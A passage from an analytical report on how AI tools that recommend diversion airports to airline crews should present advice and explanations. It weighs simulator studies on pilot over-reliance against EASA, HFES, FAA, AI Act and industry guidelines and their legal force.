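The Hanover result is evidence against giving recommendations to a pilot flying alone, even though that pilot has more to do and nobody to share it with. All 32 pilots were alone, and recommendations misled them most. They had no colleague to ask about traffic, although Skitka's results with pairs of students suggest that a second person catches less than one would hope. If one of two pilots falls ill, the other might do best with a tool that gathers the information and reads out the few airports that meet the basic requirements.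 If nobody on board can fly, nobody is competent to use a recommendation, so the aircraft needs automation that chooses an airport and lands there. Garmin's Autoland for small aircraft, in service since 2020, does this and goes well beyond decision support.

A recommendation can also bring up an airport that the crew would not have considered. Four pilots in the simulator study mentioned this kind of benefit. Before the experiment, a separate group of four pilots discussing the heart attack scenario said they would fly to Faro or back to Tenerife because they preferred to stay in Europe. In the simulator, 31 of 32 pilots chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer than Faro. These included seven of the eight pilots with the plain table, so a list sorted by time was enough to overcome the preference for Europe in this case. A sorted list might not be enough if the best airport had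 no serious weakness but ranked far down on every factor.

A tool can preserve much of this benefit by waiting to give its recommendation until the crew has named an airport, then confirming that choice or suggesting another. One pilot compared the tool to a good captain, who withholds his opinion until the first officer has spoken so that the two can correct each other. Zhang notes that designs which make people answer first have reduced over-reliance in other experiments, but that users dislike them. These designs also give people no help while they are thinking, which hints could provide.

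The pilots disagreed about how much the tool should judge. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One wanted the tool to keep to hard facts such as wind and fuel and leave company preferences to the crew. Another wanted it to recognise when an emergency is serious enough to justify landing outside a normal limit. All the pilots found the hints acceptable, but seven stressed that the marks had to make sense.

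The evidence is too thin for firm rules. As a starting point for further tests, it suggests something like this:

| Situation | Design to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to act, narrow and well-tested task | A direct instruction | The crew follows a wrong instruction |
| Minutes to act, crew has a plan | Hints in the cruise, then a recommendation to confirm the plan | The crew prepared for a different emergency |
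| A long checklist comes before the choice | A short update on what has changed, then hints | The crew returns to an outdated plan or accepts the first suggestion |
| Plenty of time, many outside factors | Hints and editable criteria, with any recommendation after the crew's own choice | The crew treats an unmarked airport as safe |

The A320 with one failed hydraulic system falls between the last two rows. Its crew has at most 40 minutes before the fog may close C, and must finish a checklist first. A tool for this crew should first show what has changed at A, B and C since the failure, and recommend an airport only after the pilots have named their own choice.

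## What the published guidelines ask for

Published guidelines describe most of the parts of such a tool, but some of their advice would get in its way. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 is a good place to start because its examples include a "cognitive assistant" that gives the crew the best diversion option. The paper sets numbered objectives for applicants, the companies that seek approval. For many objectives, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of meeting the objective that it expects to accept. Objective numbers start with EXP for explanations and monitoring, and with HF for how people and AI systems work together.

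### Which tools need explanations

How much explanation EASA expects depends on the AI's level. At level 1A, where a tool only helps a person perceive something, applicants can follow the existing rules for interface design, because EASA assumes the person's work will not change. From level 1B, users need explanations to decide or act on the AI's output. At level 2, they also need explanations to work with a system that takes actions. In the lower half of level 3, one person on the ground might manage several drones without watching any of them continuously, and would need enough information to override one. A fully autonomous system has no end user, so it does not have to provide explanations in operation.

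EASA lists an AI-enhanced conflict probe as an example of level 1A, which seems too lenient. Controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study were less likely to detect conflicts with an imperfect aid than when working manually, although they were still responsible for keeping aircraft apart. If the learned part of the probe tends to miss conflicts between climbing aircraft, the controller needs to know that as much as a pilot needs to know the weaknesses of a diversion adviser. The controller does not, however, need the probe's reasoning for every pair of aircraft.

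### What goes into an explanation

Under EXP-10, the applicant works out how much explanation each output needs. The A320's new landing distance may need only a statement of its assumptions, such as a wet runway and one failed hydraulic system, while a ranking of airports needs more. Under EXP-11, the explanation should be presented in a clear and unambiguous form that the user can take in while doing the task.

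EXP-12 sets the test of relevance, which is that the user can judge from the explanation whether the advice is appropriate. EASA lists six kinds of content that might help. For Airport C, they could look like this:

| Content | Possible text on the A320's screen |
|---|---|
| Goal | Enough runway to stop with one hydraulic system lost |
| Training background | Trained on this airline's diversions in Europe |
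| Reasoning | Runway counted most, then wind, then distance |
| Facts considered | Runway, wind, visibility and fuel |
| Trade-off | 25 more minutes in the air than A, for a longer runway |
| Sources | Airport forecast, issued 50 minutes ago |

This is a good list, and the line on sources matches what the pilots in Ternus's study asked for. The test is much harder to meet than the list suggests. A screen could show all six lines and still leave the crew unable to tell whether C's light wind is worth the risk of fog. The highlighted words left people judging difficult biographies with the same problem. To show that a screen passes, an applicant would have to give crews both right and wrong recommendations and count how many of each they accept. EASA's text for EXP-12 describes contents and does not call for such a count.

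The line on reasoning also takes more work for the neural network than for the weighted sum. The designer can copy the weighted sum's weights from the formula, but the neural network's line has to be a post-hoc explanation that the applicant must show is sound.

### An objective without a method

Under EXP-17, a single-sentence objective, the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid. This is probably the most important explanation objective for an opaque model, because a clear and prompt explanation does harm if it is false. EASA offers no anticipated means of compliance for it.

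A valid explanation would at least state correct facts that affected the output. Developers can check whether a fact affected the output by changing that input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The Shapley chart that attributed 30 points to the weather would fail this check for the model in which fog takes 40 points off the airport. An applicant could run such checks on thousands of cases and report how often the explanation predicted the change correctly, though someone would still have to decide what rate is good enough.

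One British project has tried to apply the objective. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) concerns a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of the country's en route airspace, in which AI agents control simulated traffic. Controllers traditionally plan with flight strips, which list each aircraft's route and instructions. The twin can display the agents' plans as similar strips for human experts to assess. This suits an agent that goes on to act, because observers can check whether it follows the plan on its strip. A diversion adviser only produces a ranking, so in service it takes no later actions against which its stated reasons could be checked.

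### How much detail, and when

Under EXP-13, the applicant sets the level of detail in an explanation according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. A novice may need more detail than an expert, and a busy crew needs less because it has no time to absorb a long explanation. Where a product allows customisation, users should be able to change the level (EXP-14). EASA suggests that the designer set a default, that users choose a level beforehand, or that the system adjust it to the circumstances within fixed bounds.

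In EXP-15 and EXP-16, EASA asks applicants to plan when explanations appear and to let users request more. It treats training as "latent explainability", since a pilot who has learned how a tool works can often supply the reason for its output. A system should tell the crew before it takes an automatic action that affects the flight. For example, it should tell them before lowering the landing gear, because the gear changes the aircraft's performance. Early notice also helps to avoid startling the crew. The diversion adviser would therefore announce that C is about to lose first place before reordering the list the captain is using.

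EASA also lists cases in which the explanation can come afterwards, such as time-critical situations, where it sees no need for or benefit from a real-time explanation. That is reasonable when a system acts in seconds, but it conflicts with EXP-12 when the crew makes the decision, because an explanation that appears after the aircraft has turned towards C can't help them judge whether to go there.

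### Confidence and operating limits

Under EXP-04, a system should be able to indicate its confidence in an output, based on measurements or on an estimate of the uncertainty. Under EXP-18, training and instructions should include procedures for responding to warnings from the monitoring of confidence or of the operational design domain. Users should also learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to respond (EXP-19). The procedures could be the most useful part for a crew in an emergency, because a captain who sees "C, 45%" won't know what to do without a rule such as "below 50%, compare the two best airports yourself".

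These three objectives alone would still allow the adviser to show 90% even in storms, because that figure comes from real measurements. A guideline could prevent this by specifying that the adviser show its measured accuracy in the present conditions, or state that there are too few cases to measure it.

### When the AI is a teammate

Objectives HF-01 onward apply from level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming. In cooperation, the system carries out tasks assigned in advance to help users reach their goals. In collaboration, the user and the system share a goal, exchange strategies and can argue about them. EASA's example of collaboration is a virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with one human pilot.

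Such a system should form its own picture of the situation, support the crew's awareness and help keep the two consistent. It should ask the crew to cross-check decisions where procedures call for it. When it finds a better plan than the crew's, it should propose that plan, give reasons and be able to handle a refusal. It should also detect poor decisions under time pressure and help the user. Further objectives cover speech and other ways of interacting, and what happens when the user makes an error or the system fails.

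These objectives go well beyond a level 1B adviser, but a tool that comments on the crew's plan resembles the design that seemed most promising for diversions. The Hanover scenario shows a risk of this approach. If a pilot avoided Hanover because other diverted flights were filling it, a tool without traffic data would still rate it as an excellent airport. If the tool then warned that avoiding Hanover was a poor decision, it might push the pilot into the wrong one. A system that criticises the user's decisions therefore needs a quick way for the user to enter "traffic" as a reason, and it has to stop issuing the warning once the user gives a reason that it cannot assess.

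### What the newer drafts change

EASA has published two drafts since then. The first, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025, proposes "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone blog, they cover levels 1 and 2 and exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic. DS.AI.170, a clause on human-centred design, covers operational explainability, shared awareness between person and AI, changes in who does which task, and error handling. The 2024 paper spreads these subjects across many EXP and HF objectives.

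EASA has also described the purpose of explanations somewhat differently in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade press article. The agency says that explainability and human-centred design should ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene. EXP-12 is about judging one piece of advice, which people often can't do. Knowing the conditions in which the tool tends to fail is a more modest aim, and the experiments on confidence and operating limits suggest it is also more achievable.

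The draft does not allow a safety-related system to keep learning in service. Developers have to train a new version offline, introduce it through a controlled and documented change, and monitor its performance afterwards. The diversion network therefore can't change without a deliberate update.

Over-reliance has moved as well. The 2024 framework treated it partly as a matter of ethics, but a slide by Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* puts it under human factors. That is a better place for it, since the remedies include displays, procedures and training. The move also puts over-reliance beside the advice on explanations, some of which could make it worse.

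The second draft, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, was open for comments until 12 August 2026. EASA broadened it to include symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. These additions affect what an accurate explanation could contain. A rule-based system can show the rule it applied. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, the developers can at least state what they rewarded, much as the engineers behind ACAS X can state their penalties, but this would not explain why the model put C first today. The draft also extends the guidance to level 3, where the user may have to understand a situation that began when nobody was monitoring it.

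The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would go further. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. Taken literally, this would exclude the diversion network but probably not ACAS X, because the engineers can explain its tables. The association also fears that a tool at the edge of its operating limits may produce a made-up answer without warning the user. Banning opaque models would not remove that risk, because the readable weighted sum will also rank airports in conditions its designers never considered.

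### Advice from outside EASA

The FAA's 2019 handbook on decision support tools, by Zingale and Woroch, has the most direct advice on how many options to show. It recommends several when a tool's reliability is low and fewer when workload is high. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites newer American guidance, a 2025 document on human factors in the integration of AI and machine learning into FAA systems.

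HFES offers 11 recommendations, seven of them specifically for safety-critical uses. They distinguish explanation, which gives the reasons for an output, from transparency, which is live information on how well the AI is performing. A transparent tool shows its mode, its assessment of the situation, the reliability of its data and its confidence. Users should also be able to find out which factors it leaves out. For the pilots diverting from Hamburg, that would have meant a line such as "traffic not included". Most of the pilots who received recommendations chose Hanover even though they had been told something similar in advance, so another experiment would be needed to test whether an on-screen reminder works better.

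Most of the HFES recommendations describe features, but one concerns results. Makers must test a safety-critical system with representative users in realistic conditions and demonstrate that people can detect its failures and take control in time, even when inattentive or busy with other tasks. A company could not satisfy this recommendation with a page that nobody opens, as it could a demand for explanations.

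HFES adds that such systems should be at least as safe as manual operation, both when the AI is reliable and when it is not. This may be too strict for a system that only gives advice. The students in Skitka's study did better overall with their aid, but much worse when it gave a wrong instruction. Read literally, the HFES standard would reject such an aid. A more workable rule might require better results overall and limit the harm when the advice is wrong, because one very bad diversion can outweigh many slightly better ones.

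Microsoft and Google wrote their guidelines mainly for designers of ordinary software. Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction in 2019, after 49 design practitioners had tried them on 20 popular products. The exercise showed that designers could apply the guidelines to products such as music recommenders and navigation apps, but not that following them makes pilots safer. Microsoft later built the guidelines into a toolkit for product teams. Google published its People + AI Guidebook in 2019 and revised it in 2021. The guidebook's most useful advice for a cockpit is to show the system's confidence only if tests find that it helps people decide, and to explain part of a system when a complete explanation would be impossible or confusing.

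| Subject | EASA, 2024 paper | HFES | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and limits | Tell users of unsafe operating conditions | Disclose known limits and how well the AI can handle the current situation | Make clear what the system can do | Set realistic expectations early |
| Explanation | Clear, relevant, valid and suitably detailed | Reasons for each output, fitted to the user | Make clear why the system did something | Partial explanations where full ones don't help |
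| Confidence | Indicate it, with procedures for warnings | Show it, with the reliability of the data | Make clear how well the system works; do less when in doubt | Show it only if it helps |
| Timing | Plan it by urgency; more on request | Live status and timely alerts | Act or interrupt according to the user's current task | Explain at the moment of use |
| Correction | Respond to a rejected proposal (teaming) | Provide override controls | Make it easy to dismiss or correct the output | Let users give feedback and take control |
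| Training | How the tool works and what to do after a warning | From the developer, with evidence that it works | Not among the 18 | Introduce the product in stages |
| Change after updates | Controlled, documented changes (2025 draft) | New training with every update | Adapt cautiously and notify users | Prepare users for changes in behaviour |

Under all four sets of guidelines, a tool should disclose what it can do, give reasons and leave the user in control. The guidelines differ most on confidence and training, partly because the developers of a music app, for example, can't require listeners to take a course.

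The table leaves out *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), which offers a method of designing a tool. The SafeTeam Consortium, a European research project, wrote it for teams with little or no experience of human factors, and aims at "80% of the results for 20% of the cost". The team first breaks the present work into a hierarchy of tasks, then divides these between the person and the assistant, and finally looks for risks in that division. Teams with human factors specialists should use more complete methods, and the consortium acknowledges that its own does not solve every interface design problem.

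For a tool that recommends diversion airports, the breakdown of tasks might be more useful than another rule about explanations. The consortium warns that designers may underestimate what people contribute to safety if they don't understand it well. For example, a captain might avoid Hanover because half of Hamburg's traffic will go there, even though no checklist includes that task. If the design team learns about this task by interviewing pilots, it can add traffic data to the tool or make clear that this part of the decision is left to the crew. Otherwise, the tool may explain its recommendations perfectly and still send too many aircraft to Hanover.

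### One screen for the A320

Suppose a designer follows all this advice for the A320 with one failed hydraulic system. Six kinds of explanation for each of three airports make 18 statements, before any confidence figures or warnings. At five seconds each, the crew would need a minute and a half just to read them. A more usable screen would spread the content out:

| When it appears | Content |
|---|---|
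| Always | Stopping margin, crosswind against the limit, and forecast for the time of arrival at A, B and C, each with its age |
| Always | "Traffic and night closures not included" |
| When it applies | A warning that conditions lie outside the tool's operating limits, which also removes any ranking |
| After the crew names an airport | The tool's own choice, with its strongest point and its main risk |
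| On request | The other reasons, the training background, and accuracy in similar conditions |

Most of the screen's design follows from the guidelines. Showing sources and giving details on request come from EASA, and the line on missing factors comes from HFES. HFES also asks that a system return to a safe state when it can't perform properly, which for this adviser means showing a plain table of facts without a ranking. The rule that the crew chooses first comes from research on pilots and lay people, and is harder to find in the guidelines. The guidelines conflict with each other in several places, so the screen departs from some of their advice.

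### Full explanations for a busy crew

HFES recommends that a system explain why it makes each recommendation, including the relevant context. EASA also wants explanations that are detailed enough to judge the advice by, but accepts that detail takes more mental effort and that short explanations suit urgent situations. It calls for a trade-off without saying which details to drop first.

Two questions could settle whether to show an item on the screen in most cases. Could it plausibly change the crew's choice, and can the crew check it in the time available? The fog forecast for C meets both tests, so it stays on the screen even when the captain is very busy. The crew can't check the order in which the model weighed runway and wind in that time, so that item can wait. The model's training background would matter on a flight outside Europe, but a warning about operating limits handles that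 better than a line the crew has to interpret.

In very urgent cases, such as the loss of a second hydraulic system, the crew may have time to consider only one suggested airport and one warning. If the designer can't make the advice reliable enough to follow on that basis, changing the explanation won't solve the problem.

### A highlighted best option

HFES warns about anchoring, but none of its 11 recommendations is to delay the system's advice or leave it out. Its recommendations on explanation and transparency are about adding information around advice that is already on the screen. EASA's example of a diversion assistant also starts from an "optimised" option. Taken to the extreme, the FAA handbook's advice to show fewer options under high workload would mean showing a single airport.

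In the simulator, the recommendations led most of the pilots who saw them to choose Hanover. That study was small, and a pilot who is about to overlook the best airport may need a suggestion, but the result gives reason to doubt that more information around a highlighted answer will restore independent judgement. Testing as HFES recommends would expose this problem, provided that some scenarios contain plausible but wrong advice. A company that tested only with correct recommendations would miss it, and would find that crews decide quickly, agree with the tool and like it.

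Guidelines could let the time available determine whether the crew or the tool goes first. If the crew has minutes, the tool would give its recommendation only after the crew has chosen. If the crew has only seconds, the tool would give its recommendation first, and the applicant would have to show much higher reliability for that function. Switching between the two would be difficult because a tool that suddenly starts issuing instructions could startle the crew, and crews would need to practise with both.

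### Personal settings in a shared cockpit

EASA says that users should be able to set the level of detail where the product allows it, and that a system might adjust the level by itself. Microsoft's guidelines include learning from users' behaviour and adapting cautiously. Both aims make sense for a phone with one user, but an airliner has two pilots, who often haven't flown together before.

Personal settings can give two pilots different information without anyone noticing. If the captain's tablet shows short explanations and the first officer's shows full ones, the first officer may see how old the forecast is while the captain does not. EASA recognises a similar problem under EXP-12, where it describes both pilots' use of the same data sources as "fundamental".

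Automatic adjustment adds a different risk. Suppose the display hides minor items as workload rises, and C has no fog symbol. The crew can't tell whether the forecast has no fog or the display has hidden the symbol. A designer can avoid this by specifying which safety items always appear and letting settings affect only the rest. One shared setting per flight, chosen before departure, would also help.

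Personalising the ranking is more dangerous than personalising the display. Two captains with the same aircraft, fault and weather could then receive different advice, and a first officer who learned what to expect from the tool with one captain would have the wrong expectations with the other. A tool that learned each captain's preferences in flight would also break the draft rule against learning in service. Developers therefore can't apply Microsoft's guideline on learning from users to the cockpit unchanged. They could still collect crews' reasons for rejecting advice and use them, after review, to train the next version for everyone.

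### Training after every update

HFES recommends new training each time the AI software changes. In its explanation, HFES is more moderate and asks for follow-on training when an update affects how the AI behaves or how people control it. If crews had to train for every update and the manufacturer issued one each month, they would attend 12 courses a year for a tool whose most important function they might use once in several years. They would probably stop paying attention to the courses.

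Ignoring updates would be worse, because EASA relies partly on latent explainability, the knowledge pilots bring from training, and an update can make that knowledge false. A crew that has learned the adviser ignores traffic will mentally correct for it. If the new version includes traffic, then traffic is counted twice and the crew may reject a good airport.

Manufacturers could find out which updates need training by running the old and new versions on the same set of past cases. If the recommended airport changes in 10 of 500 cases, and seven of those involve snow, crews need a short lesson on how the new version handles snow. If nothing changes, a note is probably enough, though the 500 cases may not include one where an important difference would show up. This test would fit with both EASA's rule on controlled changes and Microsoft's advice to notify users, though neither goes into this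 much detail.

### Fewer details for a crew that trusts the tool

Under EXP-13, EASA writes that a user who trusts the system "might accept an explanation with fewer details", while a user with low trust might ask for more information to build trust and accept the decision. This is a plausible description of how people behave, but EASA also makes it a rule for design by naming general trust as one of the factors the applicant should use to set the level of detail.

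The rule works against the aim of preventing over-reliance. The people most likely to follow wrong advice without checking are often those who trust the tool too much, and the rule would give them the least information to check it with. Less detail can then increase their trust further. Suppose 5 of 100 routine recommendations are wrong, and a crew notices four of the errors with detailed explanations but only one with short ones. The tool would appear to the crew to be right 96 times in 100 with detailed explanations and 99 times with short ones, when it is actually right 95 times in both cases. If a designer responds to the higher trust by shortening the explanations again, the tool will appear even more accurate.

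EASA's wording treats acceptance as the goal of giving extra information to users with low trust, but some of these users distrust the tool for good reasons. If the tool did poorly in last winter's storms, a helpful explanation during the next storm might confirm the captain's doubts and lead the captain to reject its advice. EASA also lists reinforcing trust as one reason for explaining a decision after the event, but an explanation that reveals a mistake should reduce trust.

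EASA's position has some merit. A crew that has used the tool for years and knows its limits may be right to trust it, and has little use for a long explanation of a routine message. Experienced controllers in the ARTIMATION tests preferred the plainest display. EASA also treats trust as only one of several factors and lets users request more details. If users who trust the tool never open the longer explanation, they lose little when it is removed.

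But trust is a poor predictor of what people will do with advice. Skitka's students underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Under EASA's criterion, they might have counted as low-trust users who needed more persuasion. General trust also concerns the tool as a whole, while a crew's need for detail depends on the current flight, for example on whether the forecast is old, a failure is unusual or a choice will soon be irreversible.

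EASA's more recent wording, in its September 2026 paper, offers a better basis. It says the level of explanation should fit "the safety and operational context", and this summary does not mention the user's trust. For the A320, that would mean a fixed minimum for every crew: the stopping margins, the crosswinds, the forecasts and their ages, and the factors the tool leaves out. Crews could shorten everything else. Before cutting the minimum for experienced users, an applicant would have to show that those users catch planted errors as often with the short version as with the full one. An example of a planted error is ranking C first with the fog forecast missing.

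## The legal force and practical effect of the guidelines

A company building a diversion adviser could read all the guidelines from EASA, HFES, Microsoft and Google and still not display the age of the weather forecast. The fourth step of the argument holds only if companies follow such advice voluntarily or an authority requires them to. So far, authorities have mostly imposed such requirements one project at a time.

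The guidelines from HFES and the software companies are voluntary. EASA's concept papers aren't binding by themselves either, but they describe what EASA expects to ask for, so a company that ignores them may have to redesign its product later. A special condition does bind the applicant whose novel design it covers. An acceptable means of compliance is a method that EASA has agreed will satisfy a requirement. An applicant may use another method but has to persuade EASA that it satisfies the requirement too.

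EU regulations bind everyone they cover. EASA's certification specifications, such as CS-25 for large aeroplanes, are technical standards that become binding when EASA includes them in the list of requirements for a particular aircraft.

### The cockpit requirement that already exists

EASA has had a human factors requirement for airliner cockpits, CS 25.1302, since 2007, and the United States adopted a nearly identical one in 2013. Both cover installed equipment the crew uses in flight. The equipment must give pilots the information and controls they need for their tasks, in a clear and unambiguous form and in time to use them. Its behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous, and pilots must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also let pilots manage the errors they can be expected to make.

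An authority could already use this requirement against a diversion adviser where the forecast is three pages deep. The requirement to be "predictable" might be harder for the neural network to meet. A frozen network ranks airports the same way for the same inputs, but a crew can't anticipate how much fog would move Airport C from the top of the ranking. If EASA expects pilots to be able to anticipate the tool's behaviour, an opaque adviser could fail a requirement that predates all the concept papers.

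CS 25.1302 does not mention reasons or confidence figures. It is also better suited to equipment that either works or fails than to a decision-support system that can work as designed and still recommend the wrong airport.

A company may be able to avoid the requirement by putting the adviser on a tablet, as Zhang and colleagues did in their simulator. Tablet applications come under the rules for electronic flight bags, the devices that replaced paper charts and manuals. The airline then needs the approval, and someone has to assess the interface against human factors principles. The rules allow only applications whose malfunction or misuse would have at most minor effects. A chart viewer meets that condition, but a tool that might recommend a short runway for a damaged A320 would be much harder to justify.

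### How a concept paper became a condition of approval

EASA published its first concept paper on machine learning in December 2021. Four months later, after a company proposed a system containing a neural network, the agency issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). It requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the concept paper's main chapter and to plan the system's development accordingly. The concept paper's advice on explanations therefore became a condition of approval for the projects concerned.

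EASA did not consult the public on the special condition because it had already consulted on the concept paper for ten weeks in 2021. Anyone who skipped that consultation because the paper was only guidance lost the chance to comment on text that soon became enforceable. The same could happen with the draft that was open for comments this summer, which is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current roadmap.

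EASA justified the special condition by saying that the specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. But it cited only two general paragraphs on systems and equipment, not the separate part that covers the cockpit interface. The special condition is therefore good evidence that EASA wanted more than the existing text, but weaker evidence that the existing human factors requirements would have been inadequate.

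### Two proposals, one still to come

A special condition has to be applied project by project, but EASA said when it published its 2024 concept paper that RMT.0742, its rulemaking task on trustworthy AI, would help turn the paper's guidance into generic rules.

The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains that generic framework. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. The comment period for the first proposal closed in March. On 10 September, Ryan reported that EASA's system still listed the first proposal as awaiting responses to the comments, and that the second had not yet been published. There was still no sign of the second proposal by early October.

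The first proposal describes what trustworthy AI needs, including human-centred design, and the second is supposed to connect those needs to approvals. Until that happens, the clause on human-centred design does not apply to any cockpit system, including the adviser. EASA also has to answer the comments, and the European Commission has to adopt any changes to EU regulations. Waller's slides show this phase of EASA's work running until 2027, so a binding rule before then looks unlikely.

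| Document | Status in early October 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| HFES, Microsoft and Google guidelines | Published | Nobody |
| CS 25.1302 | In use | Makers of installed cockpit equipment, when it is among the aircraft's requirements |
| EASA special condition on machine learning | Final since April 2022 | Applicants whose projects it covers |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Published | Nobody, unless a special condition refers to it |
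| EASA concept paper, 2026 draft | Comments closed in August | Nobody |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA is preparing responses to comments | Nobody yet |
| Second proposal | No sign of publication | Nobody yet |

AIN quotes EASA as expecting the framework to "significantly reduce the operational safety risks" of high-risk AI. EASA's terms of reference for the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, include only a "light" impact assessment, so the rulemaking itself may not produce much evidence on whether this forecast is right.

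### How the AI Act reaches the cockpit

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, on human oversight, providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. These people must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls "automation bias", especially when the system gives recommendations.

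Awareness is a low standard, since a manufacturer could claim to meet it with a paragraph in the manual. In Skitka's experiment, reminders did not stop people from following wrong advice, and teaching them about such errors helped only partly. The duty to make overriding possible is easier to check, but a crew that doesn't suspect the advice is wrong has no reason to override it.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to a certified cockpit system. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation regulation to require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. That leaves room to adapt Article 14. For example, a stop button makes sense for a system that sorts job applications, but a crew that switches off an adviser during a diversion still needs the runway and weather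 data it displayed.

Article 108 covers airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, but not flight operations, which include the rules for an airline's tablets. EASA wants its framework to start with the three covered areas and allow for others later. For now, the AI Act has less bearing on the tablet version of the adviser than on the version built into the aircraft, although a pilot might use both in the same way.

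### The American route through single projects

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from applications rather than general guidance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the FAA's 2024 roadmap as a strategy of using existing certification processes wherever possible and learning from real projects. When a project raises a new problem, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, which records how the applicant will show compliance.

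One such project is a cruise altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. A small neural network recommends an altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper accepting this kind of evidence.

This was an easy first case because a poor cruising altitude mostly wastes fuel, and the old algorithm presumably gives Collins answers to compare with the network's. A diversion adviser has no such set of right answers. The approval also covers a means of compliance and does not show that pilots make better decisions with the tool.

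In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them as the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its operating domain, its expected error, the level of confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data. An applicant can measure most of these, unlike many of EASA's objectives on explanations. But all six describe the model, so a network could do well on all of them while the crew still follows its advice when it is wrong.

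The FAA has its own version of the cockpit requirement to cover the crew, and in 2025 it issued separate guidance on human factors for AI in the agency's own systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing before the end of 2025, said the roadmap did not yet contain detailed certification rules. They say the FAA wants AI decisions to be traceable to requirements and wants humans to be able to understand *or* oversee them. If oversight is enough, an opaque advisory system could qualify without explaining its advice.

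A joint European and American standard, ED-324, may bring the two approaches closer. Its first edition was due in mid-2026 and covers only design assurance levels C and D. The FAA worries that the standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. EASA is mainly concerned about whether it will be ready in time for RMT.0742.

### What developers wanted to know

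JARVIS, an EU-funded project, is building digital assistants for cockpits, control rooms and airports. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, asked 20 JARVIS managers and contributors what troubled them about how users and their systems interact. Two human factors experts sorted about 100 written statements into 13 topics. Human-centred design came up most often, with 15 mentions, followed by trust with 11 and interaction with 10. Explainability had eight.

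The counts are weak evidence because the whole workshop lasted 25 minutes, the group that collected the most challenges won a badge, and participants also discussed an assistant they were not working on themselves. The method produces a long list of challenges but does little to show which ones hold up a project.

The statements are more useful than the counts. Developers wanted to know how to present information without overwhelming the user, and how dynamic a system should be. Some doubted that they were building a teammate at all, and one asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?"

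Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues compared the 13 topics with a 2022 report on human-AI teaming from the US National Academies. They found related material for all of them, but often it only confirmed that the question was open. The report had no clear guidelines on how a system should behave when it interacts with a user, and the National Academies found little research on training people to work with AI. The report's advice on situation awareness, however, was specific enough for developers to use. The gaps are understandable because the National Academies had written a research agenda, mostly for military purposes, and not a design manual.

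EASA's 2024 concept paper would be a fairer test. The study did not make that comparison, but several of the developers' questions can be set beside what EASA has published:

| What developers asked | What EASA offers |
|---|---|
| How do we inform users without overwhelming them? | Principles on clarity, detail and timing, which leave the layout to the designer |
| How do we build, repair and measure trust? | Trust as one factor in choosing the level of detail |
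| What should happen when the system is wrong or stops working? | Procedures for warnings, and objectives on errors and failures for level 2 |
| How should we test the person and the AI together? | A purpose for explanations, without a required count of good and bad decisions |
| Who is responsible if the automation suddenly fails? | The question itself, on a list for authorities to ask applicants |

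The last row comes from EASA's September 2026 paper, which suggests asking who remains responsible for a decision when automation is advanced. Developers and regulators are each waiting for the other to answer that question.

Even the vocabulary causes difficulties. Although the facilitators had explained EASA's levels at the start of the workshop, participants wondered whether "cooperation" and "collaboration" were enough to describe teaming. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues themselves swap the two terms in their discussion. A guideline that depends on the difference between the terms needs to explain it, because the words are too similar to convey it on their own.

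### Whether any product has changed

The best evidence that guidelines work would be a user test comparing a product before and after its makers changed it because of a guideline. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a cockpit or control-room tool. Microsoft's 2019 trial doesn't provide this evidence, because the practitioners examined products already on the market. The British digital twin is closer, since its developers set out to meet EASA's objective on valid explanations, but it is a research system.

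The special condition is stronger evidence of the guidelines' influence. A company that needs EASA's approval and has to plan its development around the objectives will almost certainly do some things differently, at least in its documents and tests. It is less clear whether pilots will see any difference, because the first approvals Dubois expected were for runway overrun warnings and then traffic detection, and there is little to explain about a tool that only alerts the crew to a hazard.

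Products also influence the guidelines. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA developed its concept papers partly through joint research projects with industry. This is a reasonable way to write workable guidelines, but it makes their effect harder to detect, because the makers of a product that matches the guidance may have already been planning that design.

### What pilots and manufacturers ask for

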